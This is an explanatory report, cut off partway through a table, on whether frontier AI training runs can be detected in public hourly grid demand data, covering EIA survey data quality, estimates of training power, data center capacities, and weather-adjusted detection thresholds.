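# Detecting large AI training runs in public hourly electricity demand data

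## What do public hourly electricity data record, and why look there for AI training?

Public electricity demand data record how much power whole regions draw from the grid each hour. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistical agency for energy, has published them since July 2015 for almost every part of the grid in the 48 contiguous states, and several grid operators also publish their own series. Planners use these figures to decide how much generation a region needs, and researchers use them to study how weather, holidays and the economy change consumption. More recently, they have drawn interest as a way to observe AI development from outside. A training run, the weeks or months of continuous computation that produce an AI model, keeps many thousands of processors busy at once, and the largest runs can draw as much power as a city. A load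 of that size should show up in regional demand figures when it switches on, but it is much less clear whether an outsider could identify it.

Hourly demand data are appealing for detecting AI training because a developer cannot run processors without electricity, even if it keeps the model's size, training data and purpose secret. The data are free to download, and using them requires no permission or help from the developer. US law requires grid operators to file them, and EIA's survey instructions list a civil penalty of up to $10,633 a day for each violation for failing to respond. Everything filed is public, and EIA may release it in a form that identifies the grid operator, though not the customer who used the power. The archive goes back more than a decade, so an analyst can also search it for a run that nobody suspected at the time.

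A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a customer uses electricity, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount that a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. A training run that draws a steady 300 MW for 90 days would use 300 × 24 × 90 = 648,000 MWh. Customers of ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, used more than 488 million MWh in 2025, according to ERCOT's *2025 State of the Grid* (2026), so the run would account for about 0.13% of the year's energy. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, 488 million MWh is an average power of about 55.7 GW, and 300 MW is about 0.5% of that. The power comparison matters more for detection because a run can appear in hourly data only as a change in the level of demand while it lasts.

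A balancing authority matches electricity supply and demand within a defined area in real time. Some are single city utilities, while PJM, the largest by demand, covers parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. A zone is a part of a grid operator's area for which the operator publishes demand separately. A campus is one data-center site, including all its buildings and grid connections. The public data cover balancing authorities and zones, so a campus's demand appears only as part of a much larger total.

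The phrase "finding a training run" covers three tasks that need different evidence:

- **Seeing a new load** means establishing that a large consumer of electricity has appeared in an area. A campus that opens and stays open raises demand for good, so an analyst can average over many months to find it.
- **Dating a run** means fixing when a particular computation began and ended. That requires the campus's power to change noticeably at those moments. A campus that moves straight from one job to the next may draw much the same power throughout, in which case there is no edge in the series to find.
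- **Showing that the load is training** means excluding the alternatives, which include a factory, a crypto mine, and the same processors doing inference, that is, running a finished model to answer users or do tasks.

An analyst can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. For example, they might be quite sure that a zone had gained 500 MW of new demand but not know what the electricity was used for.

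### How the federal survey produces a demand figure

EIA collects its data through a survey, Form EIA-930. The survey is mandatory for every balancing authority in the contiguous states that is registered with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. EIA has put their number at 65, but not all of them serve customers. In a guide for users of the data, EIA (2016) listed ten authorities that consisted only of power plants and reported no demand. Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues (2020), in *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation*, found demand series for 56 authorities.

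The demand figure itself is a calculation, and no customer's meter enters into it. Each authority adds up the metered output of the power plants in its area, which gives net generation (NG). It then measures the flow on the lines that connect it to its neighbors, which gives total interchange (TI), counted as positive when power leaves the area. Demand (D) is the difference:

D = NG − TI

In an example from EIA's instructions, a solar plant produces 20 MWh in an hour, of which 3 MWh charge a battery, 12 MWh serve customers and 5 MWh flow to a neighboring area. The authority subtracts the battery charging from generation and reports NG as 17 and TI as 5, which leaves a demand of 12. An authority that cannot separate out its batteries may report a demand of 15 and list the 3 MWh of charging in a separate field. Anyone comparing two areas needs to know which convention each one follows, because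 added batteries can look like growth in load. Grid Status' *West Texas and Northern Virginia, Harbingers of Load Growth*, a set of charts from a company that tracks grid data, shows that by the end of 2024 midday battery charging had added several hundred megawatts on average to load in far west Texas.

Demand is calculated as the difference between two large measured totals, so an error in either one carries into demand. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, documentation from a group that cleans and republishes US energy data, gives an example of the typical mismatch, in which one balancing authority reports receiving 100 MWh from a neighbor that reports sending only 50. It also notes that subtracting reported interchange from reported generation sometimes gives a very different number from the demand the authority reported. The figures also omit electricity supplied directly by rooftop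 solar panels or a campus's own generators, because the calculation includes only generation that the balancing authority manages or observes.

EIA's survey assigns demand by physical location, regardless of supply contracts. If a customer is inside one authority's boundary but buys its power from another, its demand is counted in the area where it is located. A developer therefore cannot move a campus's demand to another area's figures by signing a supply contract with a distant utility. There are exceptions because some authorities cannot easily separate out commercial arrangements, so they agree with their neighbors on another way of reporting.

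Each value is the average power over one hour, rounded to the nearest megawatt and labeled with the time at which the hour ends. Averaging hides changes within the hour, so a load that swung between 200 and 400 MW every minute would look the same as a constant 300 MW load. This loss matters because rapid swings are one of the few things that might distinguish one kind of computing from another. Averaging also blurs starting times slightly. A 300 MW load that switched on at 2:30 would add 150 MW to the hour ending at 3:00 and 300 MW to the next, but half an hour hardly matters for a run that lasts months.

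An outsider could follow a balancing authority's total demand almost live. Authorities send a same-day file with total demand within 60 minutes of the end of each hour, and a fuller file with demand, generation and total interchange by 7 a.m. Eastern time the next day. Data on flows between particular neighbors take two days, according to EIA (2020), and data on demand for sub-regions take one or two.

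EIA collects demand twice, however, once during the day and again the next morning, and the two values can differ. Respondents who lack final data must file their best estimate and correct it within three days or as soon as they have the actual value. If they find an unexpected error of more than 10 MWh in any hour, they have 30 days to resubmit. A large training run uses much more than 10 MWh in an hour, so this rule should remove the errors that matter here, if someone notices them. Until a value is corrected, an analyst watching the live feed may be looking at an estimate.

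For some of the larger authorities, the survey also contains demand by sub-region from July 2018 onward. An authority must report sub-regions only if it already calculates them in the normal course of business, and it has up to a month to do so. Some sub-regions are utility territories, and others are weather or pricing zones. Catalyst Cooperative cautions in *core_eia930__hourly_subregion_demand*, its cleaned table of these figures, that authorities use different methods to calculate sub-region demand and to allocate it. Sub-region demand adds up to nearly, but not exactly, the authority's total. Sub-regions are still the most useful part of the survey for finding a campus because they are smaller.

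The survey does not break demand down by type of customer at any level, so homes, offices, factories and data centers are all counted in one number. EIA points to separate monthly statistics on consumption by sector, but monthly figures are far too coarse to date a training run to the day. The hourly figures are much better at showing events in which millions of customers change their behavior together. In March 2020, as schools and businesses closed for the COVID-19 pandemic, New York's grid operator reported that demand between 6 and 10 a.m. was 6 to 9% below typical patterns, and PJM's evening peaks were about 5% below what its models predicted. Five percent of PJM's average demand in 2025 would be about 4.6 GW. Even with changes on that scale, EIA noted that separating them from the effects of weather could be difficult.

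### Missing hours, implausible hours and their repair

EIA publishes each authority's numbers as received, and some are wrong. Ruggles and colleagues examined four years of hourly demand from 54 authorities, nearly 1.9 million values. They found 2.2% missing and another 0.5% implausible, such as values that were negative, zero, or unchanged for hours. Eleven authorities were each missing more than 1,000 hours. They had already excluded two other authorities whose data were too poor to repair. The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation was missing 34% of its hours, and more than 16% of the values it did report repeated the hour before. Seminole Electric Cooperative in Florida reported negative or zero demand in 13% of hours.

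Those two were among the smallest authorities, and most of the missing hours were from small and mid-sized ones. This complicates the search for training runs, because a campus makes up a larger share of demand in a smaller area, where the records are also more likely to have gaps.

EIA's screening catches only gross errors. According to Ruggles and colleagues, the agency treats an hour as anomalous if the demand value is missing, negative, zero, or at least 1.5 times the highest demand the authority has ever reported. If an authority with a record peak of 12 GW mistakenly reported 6 GW for an hour when true demand was 10 GW, the rule would miss the 4 GW error, which is several times the demand of a large campus. EIA replaces anomalous values with the authority's day-ahead forecast. If there is no forecast, it uses the previous hour's value, and if that is also unavailable, the value for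 the same hour of the previous day. At the time of that study, EIA made these replacements only when calculating regional and national totals, and left each authority's record as filed.

Researchers have therefore developed their own methods for correcting the data. Ruggles and colleagues used eight filters to flag suspect values. One compares each hour with a 48-hour moving median adjusted for the usual daily cycle. Another looks for single-hour spikes, and a third looks for sequences of hours that deviate from both the surrounding hours and the expected level. They then filled the gaps with regressions that predict an authority's demand from demand in every other authority in the same hour, its own demand one hour earlier and later, and its usual demand for that hour and time of year. They tested the method by hiding values they knew to be good and predicting them. The predictions were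 off by 3.5% on average, with averages for individual authorities ranging from 1.3% to 11%.

Catalyst Cooperative's *Timeseries Imputation* describes a later version of this work. The cooperative kept the filters but replaced the regressions with an algorithm that compares whole days across similar series. In its tests, errors fell to 2 or 3% for balancing authorities and about 1% for sub-regions. These are good results for energy modeling, but in an area that averages 10 GW, a 3.5% error is 350 MW and a 1% error is 100 MW, so a filled-in hour can be wrong by as much as a campus draws. An analyst looking for a training run should treat filled-in hours as missing.

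Repairing the data can also erase real events. In a small area, the sudden shutdown of a very large campus would look much like a series of bad readings, so a filter might delete it. In a large area, the same shutdown would be too small a share of demand to trigger the filter. Catalyst Cooperative publishes the reported values next to the repaired ones, with a code giving the reason for each change, so users can check the repairs. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) used nine years of hourly data for 22 balancing authorities to estimate how much new flexible demand the US grid could absorb. The study used EIA's adjusted values where these existed and drew straight lines across missing hours. That suits a study of annual peaks, but a straight line across the hour when a training run started would turn a step in demand into a ramp.

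Some faults, such as those caused by clock changes, leave each value looking reasonable on its own. EIA's 2016 guide reported that respondents found the days when daylight saving time starts and ends especially hard, and that the resulting one-hour shifts could persist for days or months. If an area's demand climbs by 1 GW an hour on winter mornings, a one-hour shift creates an apparent error of 1 GW every morning until somebody fixes it. The guide also listed authorities whose reporting clock did not match their location. For example, MISO, which operates much of the Midwestern grid, is mostly in the Central time zone but reported in Eastern Standard Time all year.

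Boundary changes are even harder to spot without reading the documentation. When one grid area merges into another, the recorded demand of the combined area rises permanently overnight, and a careless analyst could mistake the increase for a new data center campus. On December 1, 2018, the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation's area merged into PJM, which added its average demand of less than 0.5 GW to PJM's total without any new consumption. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, absorbed a neighboring federal area in October 2015.

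### The grid operators' own series

Several operators publish demand directly, often for areas smaller than the whole balancing authority. In one of the best-documented examples, ERCOT's *Load* page lists actual hourly demand by weather zone, forecast zone and "study area". It also lists total system demand at 15-minute intervals for the most recent hour. The 15-minute data are therefore available only for the whole system, where a single campus is hardest to see.

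ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) defines eight weather zones, each a region with a similar climate and two or three assigned weather stations. This is convenient because weather is the main effect an analyst has to remove from the data. ERCOT's market instead uses four load zones: North, South, Houston and West. These date from 2003, and the *2024 State of the Market Report* on ERCOT argues that they no longer represent the Texas market well. The West load zone and the West weather zone have different boundaries, so a demand figure for one does not apply to the other.

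PJM publishes hourly load for the territories of its member utilities. Its annual load forecast (PJM, 2026) lists about twenty such zones, including American Electric Power (AEP), which spans several states from Virginia to Michigan, and Dominion, which contains the data-center cluster of northern Virginia. PJM also obtains data on large loads from the utilities. A separate PJM report (2026) on forecast accuracy gives the large loads that utilities observed at the July 2025 peak: 5,563 MW in the Dominion zone, 1,726 MW in AEP and 623 MW in Commonwealth Edison's zone around Chicago. PJM's forecast for Dominion was 4,970 MW, almost 600 MW too low, even though PJM had the utilities' own submissions. The report omits the observed figure for the Baltimore zone because it would have revealed a single customer's consumption. The operator or utility often knows how much power a campus uses, and aggregates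 the public data partly to keep that information private.

New York's grid operator, NYISO, publishes load for eleven zones at five-minute intervals. MISO and SPP absorbed many small balancing authorities, and Catalyst Cooperative notes that the codes of those former authorities also appear among the sub-region codes in EIA's survey, so an analyst can follow some of the old areas after a merger. Apart from scattered public data for individual substations, zones and sub-regions like these are the smallest areas for which US demand is routinely available.

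In Europe, ENTSO-E, the association of transmission operators, publishes actual load on its Transparency Platform at a resolution of 15 minutes to an hour. It reports load for each bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale price. Most zones cover a whole country, but Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Italy have several each.

### How large the reporting areas are

How much a campus can stand out depends largely on the size of the area. The table below compares eight areas with a hypothetical campus that draws a constant 500 MW. The Texas averages come from the monthly figures in the *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2026) by Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market. The PJM average is calculated from the 2025 load of 810,894 gigawatt-hours reported in Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The figures for the 48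 states and for Seminole come from Ruggles and colleagues and are older and rougher.

| Area | Kind of area | Average demand (GW) | Period | A 500 MW campus as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 contiguous states | All balancing authorities | about 500 | 2015–2019 | 0.1% |
| PJM | Balancing authority | 92.6 | 2025 | 0.5% |
| ERCOT | Balancing authority | 55.7 | 2025 | 0.9% |
| ERCOT North | Load zone | 17.4 | 2025 | 2.9% |
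| ERCOT South | Load zone | 14.6 | 2025 | 3.4% |
| ERCOT Houston | Load zone | 13.9 | 2025 | 3.6% |
| ERCOT West | Load zone | 9.9 | 2025 | 5.0% |
| Seminole Electric Cooperative | Balancing authority | under 0.5 | 2015–2019 | over 100% |

Several other areas with well-known AI campuses fall in the middle of this range. The Tennessee Valley Authority's area, which includes Memphis, and PJM's AEP and Dominion zones each average very roughly 13 to 20 GW, so the same campus would make up about 3 or 4% of demand there. In the Dominion zone, it would also be hard to distinguish from the expansion of other large loads, which already drew more than 5.5 GW at the 2025 peak.

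The steadiness of an area's demand matters as well as its average size. In ERCOT's North zone, average demand was 55% higher in August 2025 than in March, while in the West zone it was only 18% higher. Grid Status reports that demand in far west Texas, long dominated by oil and gas extraction, was also almost flat through the day until batteries arrived. A new constant load should be easier to see against such steady demand than in Dallas or Houston, where air conditioning makes demand vary more.

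Demand can still grow in steady areas, and growth from other sources can be as large as a campus. Utility Dive (2026), citing the market monitor's figures, reported that PJM's average hourly load in the first seven months of 2026 was 2,061 MWh (2.2%) higher than a year earlier. That is an average increase of 2,061 MW, or about four of the hypothetical campuses. In ERCOT's West zone, average demand over the first five months of the year rose from 9.4 GW in 2025 to 10.0 GW in 2026, an increase of about 560 MW, according to the Potomac Economics figures. The zone contains Abilene, where OpenAI has one of its largest campuses, and that campus may account for much of the increase. Oil-field electrification and many smaller loads could also have caused it, and monthly averages for the zone don't separate these sources.

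## How much power does a frontier training run draw, hour by hour?

An outsider can estimate a training run's power from three numbers:

power = number of chips × average watts per chip × facility overhead

The watts per chip include the chip's share of the power used by the rest of its server, such as ordinary processors, memory and fans. The overhead is the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and electrical losses add 20%. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) gives the formula for energy, which is this power multiplied by the hours of training.

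Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, makes a good first example because Google published most of the inputs. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, quotes them from the PaLM paper. Google used 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and then 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, and measured a system power of 378.5 W per chip. Before facility overhead, that gives:

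- first 50 days: 6,144 × 378.5 W = 2.33 MW
- last 14 days: 3,072 × 378.5 W = 1.16 MW
- total energy: (6,144 × 1,200 + 3,072 × 336) × 378.5 W ≈ 3,180 MWh

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses a PUE of 1.1 for data centers owned by companies like Google. At that PUE, training PaLM would have drawn about 2.6 MW and used about 3,500 MWh. EIA reports hourly demand in whole megawatts, so the run would have raised its figure by two or three. Google trained PaLM in Mayes County, Oklahoma, according to *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of the impacts of AI's power demand. The county is in the Southwest Power Pool, where demand averages roughly 30 GW, more than 10,000 times PaLM's draw.

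### A run on 100,000 chips

By 2025, the largest runs were about 50 times bigger. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the research institute Epoch AI for EPRI, the power industry's main research organization, puts the site's peak capacity at that time at about 150 MW, or 1,500 W per chip. An H100 is rated at 700 W, but a server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Networking and cooling make up the rest of the 1,500 W.

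Those are maximum figures, and training uses less. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered one eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. While it trained a model based on the Llama 2 language model, its median power was 7.92 kW, or 990 W per chip. Even a stress test designed to push every part to its limit reached only 8.48 kW. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) predicts a slightly lower 7.3 kW for a server in a large training run. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), training the 32-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3, a family of open models, took 1.12 million chip-hours and 1.51 million kWh, or 1.35 kW per H100 including all overheads.

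The table below applies these figures to 100,000 H100s. Where a source gives only server power, the calculation uses a PUE of 1.25, the value in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* for companies other than the largest cloud providers.

| Basis | Watts per H100, with its share of the server | PUE | Power of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity (EPRI) | included in total | included in total | 150 MW |
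| Olmo 3 accounts (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*) | 1,126 | 1.2 | 135 MW |
| Metered server (Latif and colleagues) | 990 | 1.25 | 124 MW |
| 75% of the server's rating (*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*) | 956 | 1.25 | 120 MW |
| Server power model (*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*) | 913 | 1.25 | 114 MW |

The estimates of average power range from 114 to 135 MW. The true figure is probably toward the upper end, because metering a single server misses the network switches and storage that a large cluster needs. A run of 120 days, EPRI's rough figure for Grok 3, would use 360,000 MWh at 125 MW, about 100 times as much as training PaLM did.

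### Growth since 2025

EPRI estimates that the largest runs in 2025 needed 100 to 150 MW and that this would grow by 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, reaching 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The forecast comes from a simple relation:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

In recent years, the computation in the largest runs has grown by a factor of about 4 each year, while runs have become about 26% longer and chips up to 40% more efficient each year. Dividing 4 by 1.26 × 1.4 shows power draw growing by a factor of 2.27 a year. EPRI expects power to grow somewhat faster from now on because runs can't keep getting longer at that rate. Many already last about 100 days, and a run longer than about 15 months would be overtaken by one that started later on better chips. Spreading the same computation over twice as many days halves the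 change in demand but gives an analyst twice as many days to look for it.

Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most power-hungry training run to date. In August 2026, the record was still only a little over 100 MW. The chart's coverage is sparse, according to its notes, and the low figure probably reflects missing disclosures more than a halt in growth. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI, reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. Starting from EPRI's baseline of about 100 MW in early 2025, growth of between 2 and 2.9 times a year would put the largest runs at roughly 370 to 760 MW by December 2026. No developer's disclosure confirms this extrapolation.

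A capable model may need far less power, however. EPRI notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation, and that training it drew about 3 MW. That run would be no easier to see in hourly demand data than PaLM's.

### Why a campus's capacity is not a run's power

Much better figures exist for campuses, because outsiders can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates each site's IT power, the capacity available for computing equipment. Where the researchers know the type and number of chips, they multiply the number by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise, they use satellite images and permits to identify the cooling equipment and work out how much heat it could remove. On November 6, 2026, the three largest sites were:

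- New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW
- Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 MW
- OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW

Epoch AI later raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, making it the largest single site. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the single-site power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This equals a growth factor of 2.3 per year, close to EPRI's estimate for training runs.

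An analyst has to adjust these capacities before comparing them with grid data. IT power excludes cooling, for which Epoch AI typically adds 20% at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For New Carlisle, 1,037 MW of IT power becomes about 1,240 MW for the whole facility at its peak, and an average of perhaps 750 to 1,000 MW. The original estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI expects it to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which puts New Carlisle's IT power between 740 and 1,450 MW. That range is 710 MW wide, which is more power than most training runs draw.

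Even an exact figure for the campus's power would not tell us how much power a run draws. EPRI points out that a run may occupy only part of a data center, and that companies may keep their options open by building larger sites than they need. Its example is the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon has designed to support one enormous run but may use to train smaller models or serve users if runs that large prove unnecessary.

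Campuses also grow in stages, and a new stage can add as much demand as a training run. The estimate for Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW during November. In an hourly series, opening a 300 MW hall would produce the same step as starting a 300 MW training run, whatever the hall's chips were used for.

### What is left after averaging over an hour

Power during training changes from second to second. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, and their power falls during each wait. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured power ten times a second on servers with four H100s each. When they trained an image generator on 16 servers, total power moved between about 12 and 48 kW, with the widest swings while the software paused training to test the model. When they adapted a language model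 to a new task, the size of the fluctuations grew in direct proportion to the number of servers. Independent fluctuations would have partly canceled and grown only with the square root of that number. Because the servers fluctuate together, the swings become very large in a very large cluster. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers*, report fluctuations of hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

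An hourly average removes almost all of this variation. If a cluster switched between 200 and 400 MW every five seconds and the hour ended partway through a cycle, the leftover seconds would change the average by at most 0.14 MW, which is too small to show after rounding.

In hourly data, a training run appears as a plateau. Latif and colleagues took a reading every minute during an eight-hour test, and the highest was only 6% above the median. Vercellino and colleagues measured language-model jobs that took about three minutes to reach full power, so a similar start would appear in hourly data as a jump across one or two values. Power may rise a little on hot afternoons, when cooling equipment works harder, but a run that keeps the same chips busy should stay near one level for weeks.

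Power draw can also change partway through a run. PaLM's halved after 50 days, when Google reduced the number of chips. In the Olmo 3 accounts, training the 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.35 kW per chip, but the later stage that taught it to reason step by step took only about 1.02 kW. On 100,000 chips, moving from one stage to the next would lower demand from 135 to 102 MW, and an outsider could easily mistake the drop for the end of the run. Even the same task on the same server can draw different amounts of power. Latif and colleagues found that training an image classifier took 4.68 kW when the server processed 512 images at a time and 6.26 kW when it processed 4,096.

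A stoppage is visible in hourly data if it lasts long enough. The idle server at Brookhaven drew 1.86 kW, or 23% of what it drew in training. If a whole 300 MW cluster behaved the same way, a failure that halted training would cut its demand by 230 MW, to about 70 MW. A 20-minute stop would lower one hourly value by about 77 MW, and a six-hour stop would lower six values in a row by the full 230 MW. Large runs often restart from a saved copy of the model within minutes, and those interruptions would be very hard to find.

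Operators rarely release metered power profiles of whole AI facilities, so Vercellino and colleagues simulated one. They used their own server measurements and records of when researchers at Shanghai AI Lab submitted jobs to model a year at a site with 10 MW of computing equipment. When jobs occupied 80% of the servers on average, the site's median power was 7.00 MW, and it exceeded 7.12 MW only a tenth of the time. At 40% occupancy, the median was 3.27 MW, but power exceeded 6.40 MW a tenth of the time and tended to rise in the late afternoon. The site never used more than about 73% of its rated power in any simulation. Unlike a frontier run, the simulated workload consisted of thousands of small jobs a day. The simulations still show that keeping machines fully occupied flattens a site's demand, and a frontier run keeps its machines occupied for months.

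### The work that a run replaces

When a run starts, an area's demand changes by the run's power minus the power the same chips were using before. If a 300 MW run takes over chips that had been using 240 MW for other work, demand rises by only 60 MW. In ERCOT's North zone, where demand averaged 17.4 GW in 2025, a change of 300 MW would be 1.7% of the average, and 60 MW would be 0.3%.

| What the chips were doing before a 300 MW run | Their power before | Change in demand |
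|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they were not yet switched on | 0 MW | +300 MW |
| Waiting idle | about 70 MW | +230 MW |
| Mostly busy with other jobs | 240 MW | +60 MW |
| Fully busy with equally intensive jobs | 300 MW | none |

The lower rows are probably typical of an established campus. EPRI expects power demand from large AI clusters to be fairly continuous even though each run lasts only months, because the chips cost too much to leave idle. Developers also have plenty of other work for them. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on computation for research and development. Much of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. These figures exclude the computation used to serve users.

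Inference can draw almost as much power as training. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a four-chip server running a language model under heavy request load leveled off at about 2.8 kW. The same kind of server peaked at about 3 kW while training the image generator. Switching a cluster from inference to training could therefore change its power draw by less than 10%.

The same subtraction applies when the run ends. If the chips then switch to inference at 270 MW, demand falls by 30 MW, so the end of a run may be even harder to see than its start. If the company moved the 240 MW of displaced jobs to idle chips in another area, demand would rise much more there than where the training took place, and an analyst might look for the run in the wrong place.

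The start of a run is easiest to see when it is the first job on new chips, as Grok 3 nearly was. Epoch AI dates the launch of its cluster, Colossus, to September 2, 2024. EPRI reports that the main part of Grok 3's training finished in early January and that the cluster drew 5% of the peak demand of Memphis's local utility. However, the federal survey covers Memphis only as part of the Tennessee Valley Authority's area, where 150 MW is about 1% of average demand. The end of the run would have been harder to see, even in the utility's own data, because Colossus had grown to 200,000 chips by mid-February and its demand had probably risen since the run finished. The site later passed to other work, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, as its user.

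### Runs spread over several sites

A developer can also divide one run among several data centers. The chips have to keep their copies of the model consistent, so the sites exchange updates over fiber-optic cable throughout the run. The technical report on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, which EPRI quotes, describes training on several groups of 4,096 TPU v4 chips in multiple data centers. A Google researcher later said the data centers were in different metropolitan areas. At PaLM's 378.5 W per chip, each group would draw about 1.6 MW before overhead.

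The distance between sites affects how much this weakens the signal. EPRI describes clusters that Google has reportedly linked across 15 to 50 miles. Sites that close together may be in the same zone, in which case one series includes all their demand and the signal is not weakened. Sites in different zones or balancing authorities split the signal across several series. A 1 GW run spread evenly over four areas would add at most 250 MW to each. If the run replaced other work in the same proportion as in the 300 MW example, demand in each area would change by 50 MW.

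An analyst who knew all four sites could add the four demand series and recover the total change. If the random variation were equally large in each area and independent between them, the sum would have twice the variation of a single area, so the run would be half as clear as if it were all in one place. An analyst who did not know the sites would also have to search many combinations, some of which would show a rise by chance.

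For now, developers have reasons to concentrate their runs, because linking distant sites requires a lot of new fiber and delays between them make training less efficient. In October 2025, Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expected developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant can generate only about 7 GW, while frontier training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Developers are therefore most likely to split up the largest future runs, which ought to be the easiest to detect.

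## How large must a change in demand be to stand out from the weather?

Starting a training run might raise an area's demand by 60 or 300 MW, while the same demand moves by thousands of megawatts between night and day, or between a mild week and a hot one. An analyst therefore has to estimate what demand would have been without the run and look for the run in what is left over. Demand in hour t then has three parts:

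D(t) = M(t) + S(t) + R(t)

M(t) is the demand that a model predicts from the weather, the time of day and the calendar. S(t) is a lasting step, which is zero before some date and a fixed number of megawatts afterward. R(t), the residual, is the part of demand that the model does not account for. An analyst can find the step only if it is large compared with the uncertainty that the residual causes in estimates of average demand before and after that date.

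Even very large changes in demand are hard to interpret without a model. *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026) reported that ERCOT's demand averaged 74.5 GW in the week ending August 22, 2026, almost 7 GW (10%) above the highest week of summer 2025. The weather was hot and Texas had gained new customers, but the weekly averages alone do not show how much each contributed.

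### Building the weather and calendar model

Engineers face a similar problem when they check whether a renovation has cut a building's energy use. One of their standard tools is the time-of-week-and-temperature model, which the energy research organization RMI (2017) describes as 168 linked regressions, one for each hour of the week. A year of data gives each regression at least 52 observations. The model represents the effect of temperature as a series of connected straight lines, which lets predicted demand rise in both cold and hot weather.

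Grid operators use more elaborate versions. For its 2025 long-term forecast, ERCOT built a separate model for each of its eight weather zones. The candidate inputs were the month, day of the week and hour; the temperature, its square and its cube; earlier temperatures; combinations of these; and the number of homes and businesses. ERCOT fitted the models to a random 60% of the data from January 2019 to May 2024 and used the rest to select and test them. This test is too lenient for judging detection, because if the 3 p.m. value is in the test set, the model has probably been fitted to 2 p.m. or 4 p.m. on the same day. An analyst looking for a step that lasts for weeks should test the model on whole weeks or months that were left out of the fitting.

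Earlier temperatures affect demand because buildings warm up and cool down slowly. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, modeled hourly demand in New England and PJM. In New England, 74% of the heating response to a change in temperature came within a day, but 8.6% came more than a week later. Leaving out this delayed response raised the average error by 37% in New England and 29% in PJM. It would also make detection harder, because demand would stay slightly above the prediction for weeks after a cold spell, much as it would if a small new load had switched on.

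The effect of weather on demand varies by area. ERCOT ran its 2025 forecast with the weather of each year since 2008, and for the same customers, the summer peak ranged from 78.6 GW to 85.0 GW. In the Far West zone, however, demand was so insensitive to weather that ERCOT used economic scenarios to estimate the range of demand.

### Published errors for systems and zones

The most widely available measure of how well such models work is the day-ahead forecast error, the difference between the demand an operator predicted the day before and what customers then used. *System Operations Report*, a monthly presentation by PJM staff, gave an average hourly error of 1.02% for October 2025 (Smith and Kimmel, 2025). Later editions gave 1.78% for December (Smith and Kimmel, 2026), 1.75% for March (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026), 1.34% for May (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) and 1.60% for July (Smoker and Kimmel,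 2026). One percent of PJM's average demand is about 930 MW, so even October's average error was as large as the demand of a very large campus.

Forecasts for other systems are less accurate. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) found an average error of 3.14%, or 1,776 MW, in the operators' forecasts for Germany and Luxembourg from 2016 to 2019. The largest error was almost 13,000 MW. During a heat wave in July 2024, the California operator's forecasts had an average error of 4.55% and missed a peak by 3,211 MW, according to figures quoted in *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026). In Texas, ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) classes a possible underestimate of demand as "low" if it is below 1,500 MW.

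For smaller areas, the best evidence comes from load-modeling studies. Nikseresht tested a model on New England's eight zones, and *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) compared five models on the demand of individual utilities. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) where the studies report it. RMSE gives extra weight to large errors and is close to σ, the standard deviation used in a detection calculation.

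| Area | Period | Average error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM (Nikseresht) | 2019–2021 | 2.13% | 2,650 MW |
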